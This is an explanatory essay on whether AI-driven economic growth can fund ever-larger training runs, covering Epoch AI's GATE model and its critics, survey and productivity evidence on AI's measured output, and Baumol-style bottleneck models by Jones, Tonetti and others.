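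AI starts well below the point where the line begins to rise. The largest training run, at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, has to grow more than 200-fold before AI can do anything new, even with the maximum thinking time. Early investment therefore produces almost no extra output, and the planner makes it only for the output it leads to later.

GATE converts the compute left for running AI into "digital workers". Replacing one person takes 10¹⁵ operations a year on the easiest task and 10²⁴ on the hardest. All the compute available for running AI at the start could do as much of the hardest task as about 10,000 people.

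Output comes from labor and capital:

output = A × labor^0.65 × capital^0.35

labor = (∫ (work done on task i)^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

The general level of technology, A, never changes. The work done on an automated task is the sum of the work done by humans and by digital workers. GATE sets ρ to −0.65 by default. As in Davidson's model, ρ is negative, so tasks that AI can't do limit how much the other tasks can add to output.

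### One extra dollar

Suppose output rises by one dollar while the planner spends 24 percent of output on AI, as in the first year of the default run, and adds as many chips each year as it already has. For simplicity, assume all the AI spending goes to chips.

The planner spends 24 cents on AI and the rest on consumption and other capital. At this speed of expansion, chips that normally cost $1 cost $10 on average, but adding another dollar's worth costs $27. The 24 cents therefore buys less than a cent's worth of hardware at normal prices, which performs about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations a year at 10¹⁸ operations a year per dollar.

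This is enough to do the work of nine people on the easiest task, but the economy already has more digital workers for that task than it can use. On the hardest task, it would do about a hundred-millionth of one person's work. The new chips are more useful in training, where they bring the next tasks slightly closer to automation. When AI takes over those tasks, output rises and the planner again divides the gain. By then, 30 percent of the new chips have worn out.

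Whether this loop can sustain itself depends on how many tasks AI already does. GATE's default settings give an estimate of the loop's strength, assuming that there are no adjustment costs, AI labor is plentiful on every automated task, and capital has had time to catch up. Output is then proportional to 1/(1 − x)^2.54, where x is the share of tasks automated. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 percentage points to x, so 1 percent more compute raises output by 0.167/(1 − x) percent.

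Higher output also pays for research. In the long run, 1 percent more research money makes chips about 1.8 percent more efficient and software 0.4 percent, so 1 percent more output eventually gives 3.3 percent more effective compute. (Davidson's figures were about 5 and 1.25. Erdil and colleagues use similar evidence but assume that extra money adds much less than its share in useful research labor.)

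| Tasks automated | Loop strength, chips only | Loop strength with research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 1.09 |
| 70% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 5.4 |

The loop becomes self-sustaining, at a strength of 1, when AI does about 46 percent of tasks, or 83 percent without the research. The 10 percent row applies only once the training run is large enough to automate something new, and before that the strength is close to zero. Adjustment costs would raise both thresholds, and the gains from running more digital workers would lower them.

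So the growth in GATE's early years must come mainly from the planner's decision to spend a far larger share of output on AI, rather than from the loop.

### The default run

Epoch AI's announcement, also titled *GATE* (2025), reported that investment in computing hardware could exceed 10 percent of world output, about fifty times its level at the time.

Potlogea and Ho give an even higher optimal amount for total AI investment in 2025, at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. The announcement put it at 20 percent, or nearly $20 trillion a year, and called the prediction unrealistic. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had combined capital spending of about $410 billion in 2025, roughly one-sixtieth of the $25 trillion.

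Most of that money would pay for speed. If $200 billion were enough to double the existing stock of chips, $25 trillion would add only about four and a half times that stock.

To explain why such a large investment could be worthwhile, Potlogea and Ho point out that the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to AI after full automation. If automation produced that much extra output each year, bringing it forward by six months would be worth $25 trillion at face value. But the model's planner values later dollars less. With ten years of discounting and a threefold rise in consumption, each later dollar is worth about 12 cents, so a $25 trillion investment would have to bring automation forward by about four years to break even. This rough calculation leaves out any growth beyond the $50 trillion, which would make the investment more attractive.

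In the default run, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027 and by about 30 percent a year by 2035. The announcement says there will be enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast Justified Posteriors, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin (2025) read the default date for AI that can do everything as 2035 or 2040.

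Tom Cunningham's survey *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists fourteen forecasts, and GATE's is the highest. The lowest, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is an extra 0.07 percentage points a year. The only other forecast above 3 percent is the 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's scenario with full automation in twenty years.

Growth in GATE speeds up long before AI can do every task. Potlogea and Ho found that growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, though growth above 30 percent a year requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They conclude that economists have overestimated how much bottlenecks limit growth.

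That conclusion depends on how fast automation happens. If the share of tasks automated rises from 10 to 30 percent, with unlimited AI labor on those tasks, output rises by about 51 percent if capital stays the same and 89 percent once capital catches up. That is growth of 15 to 24 percent a year if it happens over three years, but only about 2 or 3 percent over twenty years with the same bottlenecks. GATE's early boom therefore relies heavily on the enormous investment that makes automation fast.

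### Less optimistic versions

Epoch AI built three optional changes into GATE to make its results less extreme. The first reduces the benefit of research as the planner sees it, because real companies don't capture all the value of what they discover. The second makes the planner unsure whether AI will ever automate everything. The third stops workers from moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones.

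Setting the research change to ten barely affected investment in 2025, but this may reflect how Epoch AI built the change more than research itself. At this setting, the planner counts only a tenth of research spending when predicting progress. Progress depends so weakly on spending in GATE that this lowers expected progress by only 28 percent, whereas a company that kept a tenth of the benefit would see its return fall by 90 percent. Epoch AI describes the method as conservative in its documentation because it also lowers the benefit to society, but the method looks like a weak test of the objection. It also leaves the return on chips unchanged.

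Uncertainty about how far automation would go had a larger effect. Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50 percent chance that automation would stop at 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it would reach all of them. The planner can't tell which is true until AI reaches 30 percent. Together with the research change, this cut AI investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, which is still around $16 trillion.

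Bottlenecks are worse when workers can't move between tasks. If AI labor is unlimited and AI does 40 percent of tasks, the labor part of the production function rises 3.7-fold when workers can move and 2.2-fold when they can't. The gap widens as AI takes over more tasks, because when workers can't move, fewer of them are left on the tasks AI doesn't do.

With all three changes, growth is 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho compare this rate to the fastest growth in East Asia during the twentieth century. Explosive growth still occurs around full automation.

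Erdil and colleagues suggest testing severe adjustment costs but publish no figures for such a run. Based on the earlier table, doubling the stock in a year would cost almost sixteen times as much at the most severe setting as at the default. That should slow the growth of compute considerably, but the planner might still spend a large share of output on compute.

Benzell and Fradkin chose the most pessimistic settings that GATE's online version allowed, and still got 10 percent growth in 2030. They objected that users should be able to choose settings under which growth never takes off. Users can't do this partly because Erdil and colleagues assume that enough compute eventually automates every task, and the settings only change how much compute that takes.

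### Criticism

Both podcasters put the chance of 23 percent growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that a software boom wouldn't be enough, because such growth would have to include people mining ore by hand and doing low-paid cleaning work.

Their main technical complaint was that the map from compute to tasks was arbitrary. Fradkin tested its steepness by moving the range over which automation happens from 55 to 40 percent of the distance to full automation. This delayed the surge in growth from 2027 to 2028. He found that suspicious, since nobody knows the right value. A one-year delay seems modest to me, but it doesn't show that a differently shaped curve would give similar results.

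Another weakness is that GATE uses the same ρ for every pair of tasks. Benzell asked how anyone would estimate how well trimming a hedge substitutes for driving a bus. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub worried more about change over time. AI might at first make experienced professionals more valuable by doing their routine work, and later supervise or replace them. A fixed ρ can't represent that, and Golub thought letting it vary could change many of GATE's qualitative predictions. He also wanted more discussion of new tasks that might appear as AI takes over old ones.

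Golub was otherwise enthusiastic. He praised the distinction between hardware and software progress and said he had not seen it in earlier work of this kind.

Both reviews criticized the planner. Golub noted that if markets were complete and research brought no benefits to others, a market would invest just as the planner does. The model leaves out the things that make the two differ, such as taxes and subsidies, so actual investment could be higher or lower than the planner's. Companies may invest too little because rivals copy their discoveries, or too much because each hopes to win the whole market. AI could also create dangers that fall on people other than its developers, in which case slower development might be better for society.

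Competing companies also repeat each other's training runs, while the planner needs only one. Benzell suggested dividing training compute by five to account for five leading developers. With GATE's default map, this would lower the share of tasks automated at a given level of spending by about 10 percentage points. He acknowledged that this change might delay everything by only a year.

Benzell was also skeptical of how the planner saves. Real people save for retirement, and countries disagree about where to build things. People who expect AI to make everyone rich might spend their money now, leaving less for chips. The parameter η already allows for some of this, but Benzell thought GATE may understate it.

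Erdil and colleagues list several of GATE's omissions. The model assumes that training data never runs short and that all computation can run in parallel. They cite research showing that delays in moving data could severely limit training beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. Under GATE's default settings, full automation needs a training run of about 10³⁴ effective operations, even with maximum thinking time. If software reached its limit, that run would still take 10³⁰ physical operations, which is within the range where these delays could begin to limit training.

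Some omissions make GATE's projections too conservative. As in Davidson's model, AI never improves technology outside computing. Erdil and colleagues left out such improvements partly because they can produce infinite consumption, which makes the planner's problem very hard to solve.

### Epoch AI's reply

Potlogea and Ho agree that the default predictions are far too aggressive, and call 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They defend the broader conclusions that AI can speed up growth more easily than they had expected and that the world may be investing too little in AI.

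For the first, Potlogea and Ho point out that growth often accelerated across different settings and that critics attack GATE from both sides. Neither argument is very strong. Every run shares the same planner and the same assumption that compute leads to full automation, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that those assumptions are right. Criticism from both sides may only mean that GATE has large errors in both directions. But Potlogea and Ho ask for a fairly small change of mind from people who think the chance of growth above 30 percent this century is under 1 percent or over 99 percent. GATE is a reasonable argument against that kind of certainty.

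The claim about investment is harder to accept. Potlogea and Ho offer several reasons why investors spend so much less than the planner, including future regulation and taxes, the unknown cost of robots, and reluctance to depart from what others are doing. They also admit that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. I think an error in the model is the most likely explanation for most of the sixtyfold gap. GATE is useful for showing that 1 percent is not a natural limit on AI spending, but it provides little evidence about where the real limit is.

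Epoch AI says in its user guide that GATE's results are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not the organization's own forecasts. Erdil, who started the project, likewise wrote in a comment quoted by Cunningham that he does not personally predict average US growth of 30 percent a year over the next ten years. He expected such growth to take longer, and also cited uncertainty about the model.

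## What AI has added to measured output so far

The economic feedback loop works only if AI makes the economy produce more. GDP figures make this hard to check because they combine spending on AI with the gains from using it. Building a data center counts as output right away, even if AI turns out to be useless. When an accounting firm uses AI, GDP rises only if the firm serves more clients or frees its staff for other useful work. Evidence for the loop has to come from gains of this second kind.

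### Data centers in the GDP figures

US statisticians count three kinds of business investment: structures, equipment, and intellectual property, which includes research and development. A data center's building, its servers and at least some of the cost of training models therefore count as investment, which is part of GDP. GDP excludes imports, so a server that an American company buys from Taiwan adds to investment but not to GDP.

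The Overshoot estimates that the AI boom had made US GDP 0.2 to 0.3 percent larger by mid-2025. That estimate uses official investment data, which probably miss some of what the biggest companies spend. Counting all the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raises it to about 0.6 percent. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of US growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, or roughly 0.4 of 2.2 percentage points. Without AI, corporate investment in equipment would have shrunk.

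The effect in 2026 could be larger. The same five companies spent $381 billion in 2025 and plan to spend $755 billion in 2026. The increase equals about 1.2 percent of US GDP, but its direct contribution to GDP must be smaller, because the companies also build abroad and import many of their chips.

Investment adds to growth only while it keeps rising. Wachter and Wachter expect the five companies to spend $1.09 trillion in 2027. That would be $335 billion more than in 2026, but a smaller increase than the year before, so their investment would add less to growth.

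The output AI has added so far does little to raise the ceiling on training budgets. Even if the whole $374 billion increase in 2026 counted toward GDP, a ceiling of 1 percent of GDP would rise by less than $4 billion.

### What executives report

The most direct evidence on the use of AI comes from company surveys. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on surveys of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Three central banks and an Australian university ran the surveys between November 2025 and January 2026. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers.

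About 69 percent of the firms were using AI, yet 89 percent of executives said it had not changed sales per employee over the past three years. More than 90 percent said it had not changed employment. On average, they estimated that AI had raised productivity by 0.29 percent over that period. The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week.

The executives expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4 percent and cutting employment by 0.7 percent, which together imply 0.8 percent more output. British executives had raised their expected productivity gain from 1.5 to 1.9 percent in less than a year.

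Executives' answers deserve some trust because results from the American and British panels have tracked GDP and employment for years, and executives have predicted their own firms' sales fairly well a year ahead. Predicting the effects of a new technology over three years is harder, and Yotzov and colleagues warn that extrapolating from the recent past can lead to large errors.

The averages are also rough. Executives chose among five answers, and Yotzov and colleagues assigned a gain of 7.5 percent to everyone who chose "more than 5 percent". Even a firm that expected to double its productivity would count as 7.5 percent. About 12 percent of firms were in this top group. If their true average were 20 percent, the overall expected gain would rise from 1.4 to about 2.9 percent. The combined average also weights countries by the number of respondents. This gives the United States, where executives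 expected a gain of 2.25 percent, much less weight than the size of its economy would.

A survey of existing firms can't measure productivity gains from new ones. A startup that builds its business around AI, for example, might be far more productive than the companies it replaces.

### The gain per ECI point

Neither Yotzov and colleagues nor Epoch AI relates these expectations to AI capability. The conversion here is new arithmetic based on their separate numbers. If the ECI keeps rising by about 15 points a year, it will gain 45 points in three years. An output gain of 0.8 percent over that time is

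0.8 percent / 45 points ≈ 0.018 percent per point

Under the earlier condition, a self-sustaining loop that runs only through training compute needs about 15 percent per point. The executives' forecast is less than 1/800 of that.

A more generous calculation would use productivity instead of output. When a firm cuts staff, those people can produce something elsewhere, so the firm's output understates the gain to the economy. The 1.4 percent productivity gain gives 0.03 percent per point, and the American figure of 2.25 percent gives 0.05 percent, which is still about 300 times too small.

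These calculations attribute the whole gain to better AI. Some of it would come from firms learning to use the AI they already have, so the response to each new point is probably even smaller. The calculations could also understate the response if executives underestimate how much AI will improve. But the conclusion would change only if a forecast were wrong by a factor of hundreds.

### More code and slightly more software

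Software should be one of the first industries to benefit from AI, since developers adopted it early and it is unusually good at their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools, and compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same calendar week a year earlier.

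The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. The table shows developers' activity after they had adopted all three, compared with using no AI.

| Measure | Activity with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
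| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Most of the extra code was never released, partly because people still have to review changes and decide what to publish.

People may start using an AI tool because they are about to begin a busy project, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks. They also ran the same test on coding tools without AI. Their estimates are still less certain than those of a randomized trial. One such trial, which they cite, found that AI agents slowed experienced developers by 19 percent in early 2025.

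Even the 30 percent may overstate the gain to users. Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new applications rose in most of them after mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months didn't rise in any. A growing share of new applications had almost no users. But good applications may take longer to find an audience, and the marketplaces don't include software that companies write for themselves.

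If software made up a twentieth of the economy and AI raised the value of all of it by 30 percent, both generous assumptions, output would be 1.5 percent higher. Much larger gains would have to come from industries where AI has so far been less useful than in programming.

### Official productivity data

If AI is raising output across many firms, the gain should eventually appear in output per hour worked. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), productivity in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Output rose 3.7 percent while hours rose 0.1 percent, as we would expect if AI were doing more of the work.

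But a single quarter's growth figure is weak evidence. Officials had just revised second-quarter growth from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, a change as large as many estimates of AI's whole effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that productivity grew by 2.1 percent over the full year. That is slightly below the average of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, so productivity growth hasn't picked up in a year when AI became much more capable.

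The longer comparison shows a larger speedup. Productivity grew by 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and has grown 0.7 percentage points faster since then. AI can't explain all of this, because the faster period began about three years before ChatGPT. If AI had caused the whole speedup, the gain would be about 0.05 percent per ECI point, the same as American executives expect.

The Tribune also reports that labor's share of output fell to 53.0 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. The share was falling long before modern AI, though this low could be an early sign of machines replacing workers. The decline matters to the loop mainly because a smaller share for wages leaves companies more profit to invest in data centers.

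### Why forecasts differ so much

Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, the lowest forecast in Cunningham's list. Total factor productivity is the part of output that more workers and capital can't explain.

He adds up savings on individual tasks, using a result known as Hulten's theorem:

gain in productivity = share of the economy AI affects × average cost saving there

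For example, saving 13 percent on tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy saves 0.65 percent overall, which is close to his total. This method works well for small changes. Its estimates stay close to today's economy because it weights each task by what people now spend on it.

Small differences in inputs matter even among economists who use Acemoglu's approach. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study of Europe by Misch and others that uses it and finds a gain of 1.1 percent in five years, more than three times his annual rate. They also cite a forecast by the Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of 1.5 extra points of labor productivity growth a year for a decade, about twenty times Acemoglu's rate. Part of that gap arises because Briggs and Kodnani forecast labor productivity, which also rises when firms add equipment, while Acemoglu estimates total factor productivity,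 which excludes that effect.

The highest forecasts, from GATE and from Korinek and Suh's scenario, assume that AI will eventually automate every task, whereas Acemoglu estimates how much firms will save on a limited set of tasks within ten years. Under the assumption of full automation, each newly automated task matters more than the last, because fewer tasks that only people can do remain to hold production back. Evidence about current productivity doesn't show which view of the future is right, but it does support Acemoglu's picture of the present. A loop that is supposed to speed up AI before full automation has to work under conditions similar to today's.

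### Gains that arrive late

A common reply is that important technologies take years to raise productivity. Demirer and colleagues recall the economist Robert Solow's 1987 observation that heavy investment in computers had not sped up productivity growth. American productivity growth later roughly doubled for about a decade from the mid-1990s.

Erik Brynjolfsson and other economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. To use a new technology well, a company has to retrain people, redesign its work and collect new data. Suppose a company with 100 employees takes five of them off their usual jobs for a year to do this. Its measured productivity falls by 5 percent, although the five are building something of lasting value. National accounts leave out most of that value because the company never sells it. Later, the new way of working raises output, and measured productivity grows faster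 than actual productivity because the earlier investment is missing from the statistics.

On the J-curve view, weak productivity now could be a sign of a coming boom. But the executives' answers don't look much like the bottom of a J-curve, because among the few who had seen any effect on productivity, more reported gains than losses in all four countries. The executives themselves use AI only lightly, which suggests that many firms have barely begun to reorganize, so the dip and the rise may both lie ahead.

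Late gains would help the loop less, because if a more capable model takes ten years to raise output, the extra income can't pay for the model's immediate successors. The gains would also have to be far larger than those from computers. If AI repeated the 1990s acceleration, which added about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, output would rise by only 0.1 percent per ECI point.

### Output that the statistics miss

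Another reply is that AI has already raised output but the official figures don't show it. Korinek and McKelvey estimated that the United States produced $219 billion of AI computing in 2025. They calculated how many hours of chip time the electricity used by data centers could power, then multiplied those hours by rental prices.

They then adjusted for quality. The price of a word fragment from a model of fixed ability has fallen by about 97 percent a year, but models' answers are now about 2.2 times as long. A dollar therefore buys roughly 16 times as much AI output as it did a year earlier. With training included, quality-adjusted AI production grew about 24-fold in 2025, while spending on it grew 2.4-fold.

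GDP shows little of this growth. When a law firm buys AI services, they are an input to its legal advice, and only the advice counts as final output. If the firm charges the same for better work, statisticians may record no change. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 percentage points higher in 2025 if every quality improvement had passed directly into final products.

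Korinek and McKelvey present these figures as an upper bound. The true effect is probably far smaller, because buying 16 times as many answers for a dollar doesn't make anyone's work 16 times better. They don't claim that the AI output missing from the statistics is now large enough to change the main growth figures much.

Even a correct adjustment would do little for training budgets. It would lower the price index and so raise real GDP, but leave nominal GDP unchanged. Developers pay for chips in dollars, so a budget capped at 1 percent of nominal GDP would buy as many chips after the correction as before.

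Korinek and McKelvey make a stronger argument about the future. Earlier technologies such as semiconductors made people more productive, so the available human time limited their effects. AI might replace labor instead. Buyers would then compare its price with a worker's wage rather than with last year's AI, and the price might stop falling so fast. In that case, growth in AI production could turn into GDP growth quite suddenly, which would be hard to predict from today's productivity figures.

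### What companies' spending implies

Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI presumably expect something in return. Wachter and Wachter use this to estimate future growth. They split the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In each sector,

output = productivity^(1 − α) × capital^α

where α is the share of income that goes to capital. A company that maximizes its value wants capital in proportion to its productivity. If companies suddenly want far more data centers, they must therefore expect the AI sector to become much more productive. Investment surges while they close the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want.

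Wachter and Wachter need AI-sector productivity to rise about 2.7-fold to explain spending through 2027. That rise alone would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, well above estimates that add up AI's effects on individual tasks. They also allow for more jumps of the same size, with a 50 percent chance of one in each of two years. The resulting gain in their highest scenario is 58 points in their abstract and about 40 in their introduction.

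This is evidence of what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. The calculation also assumes that companies invest to produce more. If some are building data centers to take customers from one another, their spending could be rational without much growth in total output. Using the result to support the economic loop would also be circular, because the growth comes from the investment it is supposed to pay for.

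The table converts the main estimates into gains per ECI point, assuming ECI rises 15 points a year. The last two columns are new calculations that use the same elasticity of 6.5 as before.

| Estimate | Extra output | Gain per ECI point | Loop strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | 0.07% a year | 0.005% | 0.0003 |
| Executives' expected output, in Yotzov and colleagues | 0.8% in three years | 0.018% | 0.001 |
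| US productivity pickup since 2019, if AI caused it all | 0.7% a year | 0.05% | 0.003 |
| Lowest scenario in Wachter and Wachter | 5% by 2030 | 0.08% | 0.005 |
| Briggs and Kodnani | 1.5% a year | 0.1% | 0.006 |
| Upper bound for 2025 in Korinek and McKelvey | 4% a year | 0.26% | 0.017 |
| Highest scenario in Wachter and Wachter | 58% by 2030 | 0.76% | 0.05 |
| Self-sustaining loop | about eightfold a year or more | about 15% | 1 |

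The estimates differ by a factor of more than 150, but all of them are far below the threshold. Even GATE's growth of 30 percent a year would amount to less than 2 percent per ECI point at the index's current pace. Cunningham and colleagues would like data that link firms' use of AI on particular tasks to those firms' output. Better data could easily change the order of the table, but the estimates would have to be much higher to show a self-sustaining loop.

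### Whether free services can pay for training

GDP leaves out consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. For AI, that difference may be large. Cunningham and colleagues cite online experiments that asked people how much money they would accept to give up chatbots, and the answers imply that the benefits to users substantially exceed AI companies' revenues.

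AI developers can't buy chips with consumer surplus. Suppose someone asks a free chatbot about a lease instead of paying a lawyer $300, then spends the money on a hotel. The user is better off, and the lawyer has an hour free for another client, but the chatbot's developer gets none of the $300 and still has to pay for the computing.

The developer could charge for the service, but the price of AI at a given level of ability falls so quickly that developers can charge high prices only for what their rivals can't yet match. It could also sell advertising, though much of the money would come from what businesses already spend on other advertisements. Either would increase the developer's share of the economy without making the economy much larger.

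A popular free service can attract investors who expect it to earn money later. Their funding can support larger training runs for years, but it depends on the developer eventually finding paying customers.

Free AI raises measured output when people use it to produce more at work. A plumber who uses a free chatbot to write quotes might have time for one more job a week. That job counts in GDP and raises the ceiling on training budgets very slightly, even though the chatbot's developer earns nothing from it.

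## Tasks AI cannot do as a limit on growth

AI could do most of the economy's work very well and still raise output only a little if the rest is necessary and only people can do it. This has already happened on a small scale in software, where developers in a study by Demirer and colleagues wrote far more code with AI but their releases rose much less. If the whole economy works the same way, the tasks left to people will determine how far the ceiling on training budgets can rise.

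The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of GDP, while industries that improve slowly take up more of it. Farm workers produce far more than they did a century ago, but a barber still needs about as long for a haircut, so food has become cheap and haircuts expensive by comparison. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

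In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied Baumol's idea to AI, which they treated as the latest stage of automation. They argued that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth, however good machines become at everything else. In their model, machines can take over nearly all tasks while growth stays modest. Growth can also become explosive, for example if AI takes over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

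### A worked example

Davidson's 2023 model and GATE both use a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. In its simplest form it is

output = A × (∫ (work on task i)^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here A is general productivity, and the elasticity σ measures how easily one task can replace another. Bottlenecks arise when σ is below 1, which makes ρ negative.

An elasticity of 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1, and the formula then describes a workshop that makes one product at a time in ten steps, each with its own crew and each taking an hour. If AI makes five of the steps instantaneous, the product takes five hours instead of ten, and output doubles. If the five idle crews join the other five, each remaining step takes half an hour. The product then takes two and a half hours, and output quadruples.

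With nine steps automated, the product takes one hour and output rises tenfold. If all ten crews then work on the last step, it takes six minutes and output rises a hundredfold. In general, if people still do a fraction f of tasks, output rises by these factors:

workers stay: (1/f)^(σ/(1 − σ))

workers move: (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Elasticity | Half of tasks, workers stay | Half of tasks, workers move | 90% of tasks, workers stay | 90% of tasks, workers move |
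| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.35 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 10 times | 215 times | 2,150 times |

Most of these gains come before AI work is unlimited. At an elasticity of 0.5, getting ten times as much work done on half of all tasks raises output by 82 percent if workers stay on their current tasks. Those tasks' share of the economy's costs falls from 50 to 9 percent, as Baumol would have expected. Another tenfold increase brings the total gain to only 98 percent.

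At an elasticity of 0.5, automating half of all tasks would raise today's $300 billion ceiling to $600 billion or $1.2 trillion, and automating 90 percent would raise it to $3 trillion or $30 trillion. After that, better AI on the same tasks would add nothing, and the ceiling could rise further only if AI took over more tasks or people got better at the ones they still do.

The larger figures rest on the assumption that displaced workers, such as former accountants, are as good as anyone at the last remaining tasks. They also leave out machines and buildings. GATE includes an option to keep displaced workers out of other tasks because that assumption about workers is doubtful.

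### Weak links

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls the tasks that hold back production "weak links". A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, suggests the economy may have needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent.

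In the preliminary draft *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify the argument using the "workers stay" formula, with the share of costs that AI eliminates in place of the share of tasks. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so free and unlimited software would raise output by 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by 0.9 percent at their preferred value of 0.3. The 2 percent gain would add $6 billion to the ceiling on training budgets.

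Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive labor accounts for a third of GDP, and calculate that making it free and unlimited would raise output by 18 percent if everyone who used to do this work stayed idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks, the labor on those tasks would double. Output would then rise by about 48 percent under the same assumptions, with capital unchanged. Even this larger gain is small, given that a third of the economy would have become free.

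Jones and Tonetti also measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Yet labor received 58 percent of income in 2023, which fits the idea that the scarce tasks left to people are paid the most.

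The measurements also suggest that automation mattered because machines have improved faster than people at their respective tasks, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If firms had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, at least 87 percent of later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened, however much the existing machines improved. Jones and Tonetti call the ChatGPT measurement "heroic", and caution is warranted because the machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1 if the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate.

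### Simulated growth paths

Jones and Tonetti simulate a future economy that spends a fixed share of output on research. New ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. Firms give a task to machines once machines are cheaper than people, so output rises and pays for more research. This is a kind of economic feedback loop, although it runs through ideas in general rather than AI compute.

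The loop has a strength, Φ, that must exceed 1 for growth to explode without population growth. It is roughly

Φ ≈ (growth in people's productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of output

The automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If people's productivity grows by 0.5 percent, the automation rate is 1.7 percent and output grows by 3 percent, Φ is about 1 (0.95 in the full calculation). If every industry improved as fast as computer manufacturing has, Φ would be about 2.

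| Assumption | Growth of output per person | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI continues past automation | 2% at the start, 2.5% by 2075 | Income is 13% above its old trend in 2060 |
| Every industry improves like computers | 4.2% at the start, over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 | Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

In newer simulations that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040. The fast case in the March draft starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year in 2020, but American output per hour has grown by only about 2.2 percent a year since late 2019.

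The slow case offers limited reassurance because its value of 0.95 is so close to the threshold that a small error in the measured automation rate could change whether the model predicts that growth will eventually explode. Even at 0.95, growth would approach 19 percent a year in the very long run. Jones and Tonetti also compare three paths in which machines eventually take over every task, approach that point without reaching it, or leave 3 percent of tasks to people forever. In the slow case, growth looks the same on all three paths for 75 years, so forecasters couldn't tell from growth figures alone which path to expect.

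### AI workers as capital

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) starts from the fact that investment can increase the number of AI workers much faster than the number of people. Once AI can replace people at nearly all tasks, investment can add labor just as it adds factories.

In standard growth theory, this can make growth explosive because more workers produce more ideas, and ideas make everyone more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth accelerates even if doubling all the inputs that investment can increase raises output by only 60 percent. They base this threshold on estimates of how quickly ideas have become harder to find.

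They also show that explosive growth is possible with no new technology at all. In their model, the growth rate is proportional to

share of output invested / (cost of an AI worker)^0.7

The exponent is labor's share in production. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (share of output invested)^(10/7)

If an AI worker needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the middle estimate for a human brain, the chips for one worker cost about $15,000. The economy then has to invest about 20 percent of its output, which is normal for a rich country.

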